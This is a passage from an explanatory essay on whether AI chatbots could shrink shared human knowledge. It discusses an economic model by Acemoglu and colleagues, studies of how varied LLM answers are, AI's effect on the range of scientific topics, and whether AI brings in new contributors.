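An elasticity of 4 means that people would cut their effort by about a third if the reward fell by 10%, which is a strong reaction. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the actual elasticity, which Kallel and El Louadi call the pivotal unknown. It probably differs between fields. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from Acemoglu and colleagues' research centre at MIT, notes that learning is less sensitive to AI in professions with mandatory training.

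#### When the model fails

The result depends on AI giving people specific advice without adding to general knowledge. That is a simplification, since a chatbot can also explain how a disease works. AI also creates new general knowledge where a computer can check the results, as with mathematical proofs. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to include this. The stock of general knowledge then can't fall to zero, though more accurate personal advice still lowers it.

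These conclusions also weaken if AI gets much better at pooling what people know, or if people can add to general knowledge without first working on a problem of their own. If adding to general knowledge were completely separate from working on one's own problems, using AI for those problems would not reduce contributions.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. Real communities include older people who teach younger ones, and Robbins argues that adding them to the model would change the results on stability.

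One policy in the model is to make AI less accurate on purpose. If knowledge had fallen too far, a government would suspend personal AI advice until knowledge recovered, then permanently cap the advice's accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible. It would also be hard to defend to a patient whose doctor was deliberately given less accurate advice, since nobody has measured the elasticity. Better ways of pooling human knowledge help at every setting of the model, so they are a safer choice.

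#### One AI for everyone

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, presents a companion model in which an AI learns from people's beliefs while people learn from the AI. When the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn. Separate AIs trained on local or specialised data do improve learning, and replacing them with a single global AI makes learning worse on at least one subject.

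### The "vicious cycle" in the press

In October 2026, the technology site TechRadar published Cawley's *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (2026), with a headline about a "vicious cycle" that could cause global knowledge collapse. The story was probably about a study with a similar warning, which the University of Copenhagen had publicised six days earlier in *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026).

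For *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 different wordings taken from real users' requests. They split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. Their measure of variety is roughly the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the real set. Four equally common claims score 4, but if one makes up 97% of the set and the others 1% each, the score is about 1.2.

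Every model gave less varied information than a basic web search. OpenAI's GPT-5, the most varied model, was at least 18.7% less varied than Google. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, but letting a model search outside sources made its answers more varied. Variety had increased since 2023 in three of the four model families.

The study measured what models write. It didn't track what people learned or forgot, so it can't show a cycle, and the trend in most model families is evidence against one. The comparison may also make web search look better than it is, because someone who reads only the first result sees few of the claims the search returned.

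### Scientists who use AI

Science is a knowledge commons where people have strong reasons to publish, so a shortage of contributions is less likely. The worry is that everyone will work on the same things. Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. Scientists who used AI in their research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

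But research that used AI covered a narrower range of topics and led to less follow-on work among scientists. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers to areas that already have plenty of data, where it automates established work instead of opening new fields. Doshi and Hauser found a similar problem on a small scale when AI helped each story writer but the stories as a whole became more alike.

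The individual gains are probably smaller than these ratios suggest, because ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may adopt AI sooner and would publish more even without it. The narrowing could also be temporary, since scientists tend to use a new tool first where it works best and may spread out as it improves. The papers span several eras of AI, and many used older, specialised methods rather than chatbots.

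*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. Papers that used AI were more novel on average and had more impact, though this depended on how the researchers used it. Papers that adapted AI to the needs of a field did well in both novelty and impact.

The two findings are compatible. If a hundred teams each apply a different new method to the same well-documented proteins, every paper may be novel while the field studies fewer topics. Whether that is a loss depends on what the teams would have studied otherwise, which publication records can't show.

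### Bringing new people in

AI may also enlarge the commons by letting more people contribute. A farmer who knows a local crop well but writes little English could use a chatbot to improve an English-language article about the crop. Someone with no programming training can now write and publish a small program. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study of customer support in which AI helped the least experienced workers most. Jiang notes that GitHub has reported rapid growth in activity.

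There is less evidence that newcomers are adding knowledge that others use. People are producing more on GitHub, but much of it may be of no use to anyone else. On Stack Overflow, posting by first-time users fell about as much as posting by experts in the six months after ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT brought no visible wave of newcomers in that period. A better test would count how many new contributors are still active after a year and how often other people use what they added.

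Translation may also carry knowledge mainly from English into other languages. Wright and colleagues compared language models' claims about particular countries with Wikipedia and found that the claims matched the English edition better than the local-language one. Farmers in a region might therefore get an outsider's account of their own crop, unless one of them adds a better one.

AI could also make sharing less work for the people who already solve problems. If the chatbot that helped Ana had offered to draft a public post about the fix, she could have checked it in two minutes instead of spending 15 minutes writing it. She would have needed a site that accepts AI-written posts, though, and Stack Overflow banned them shortly after ChatGPT appeared.
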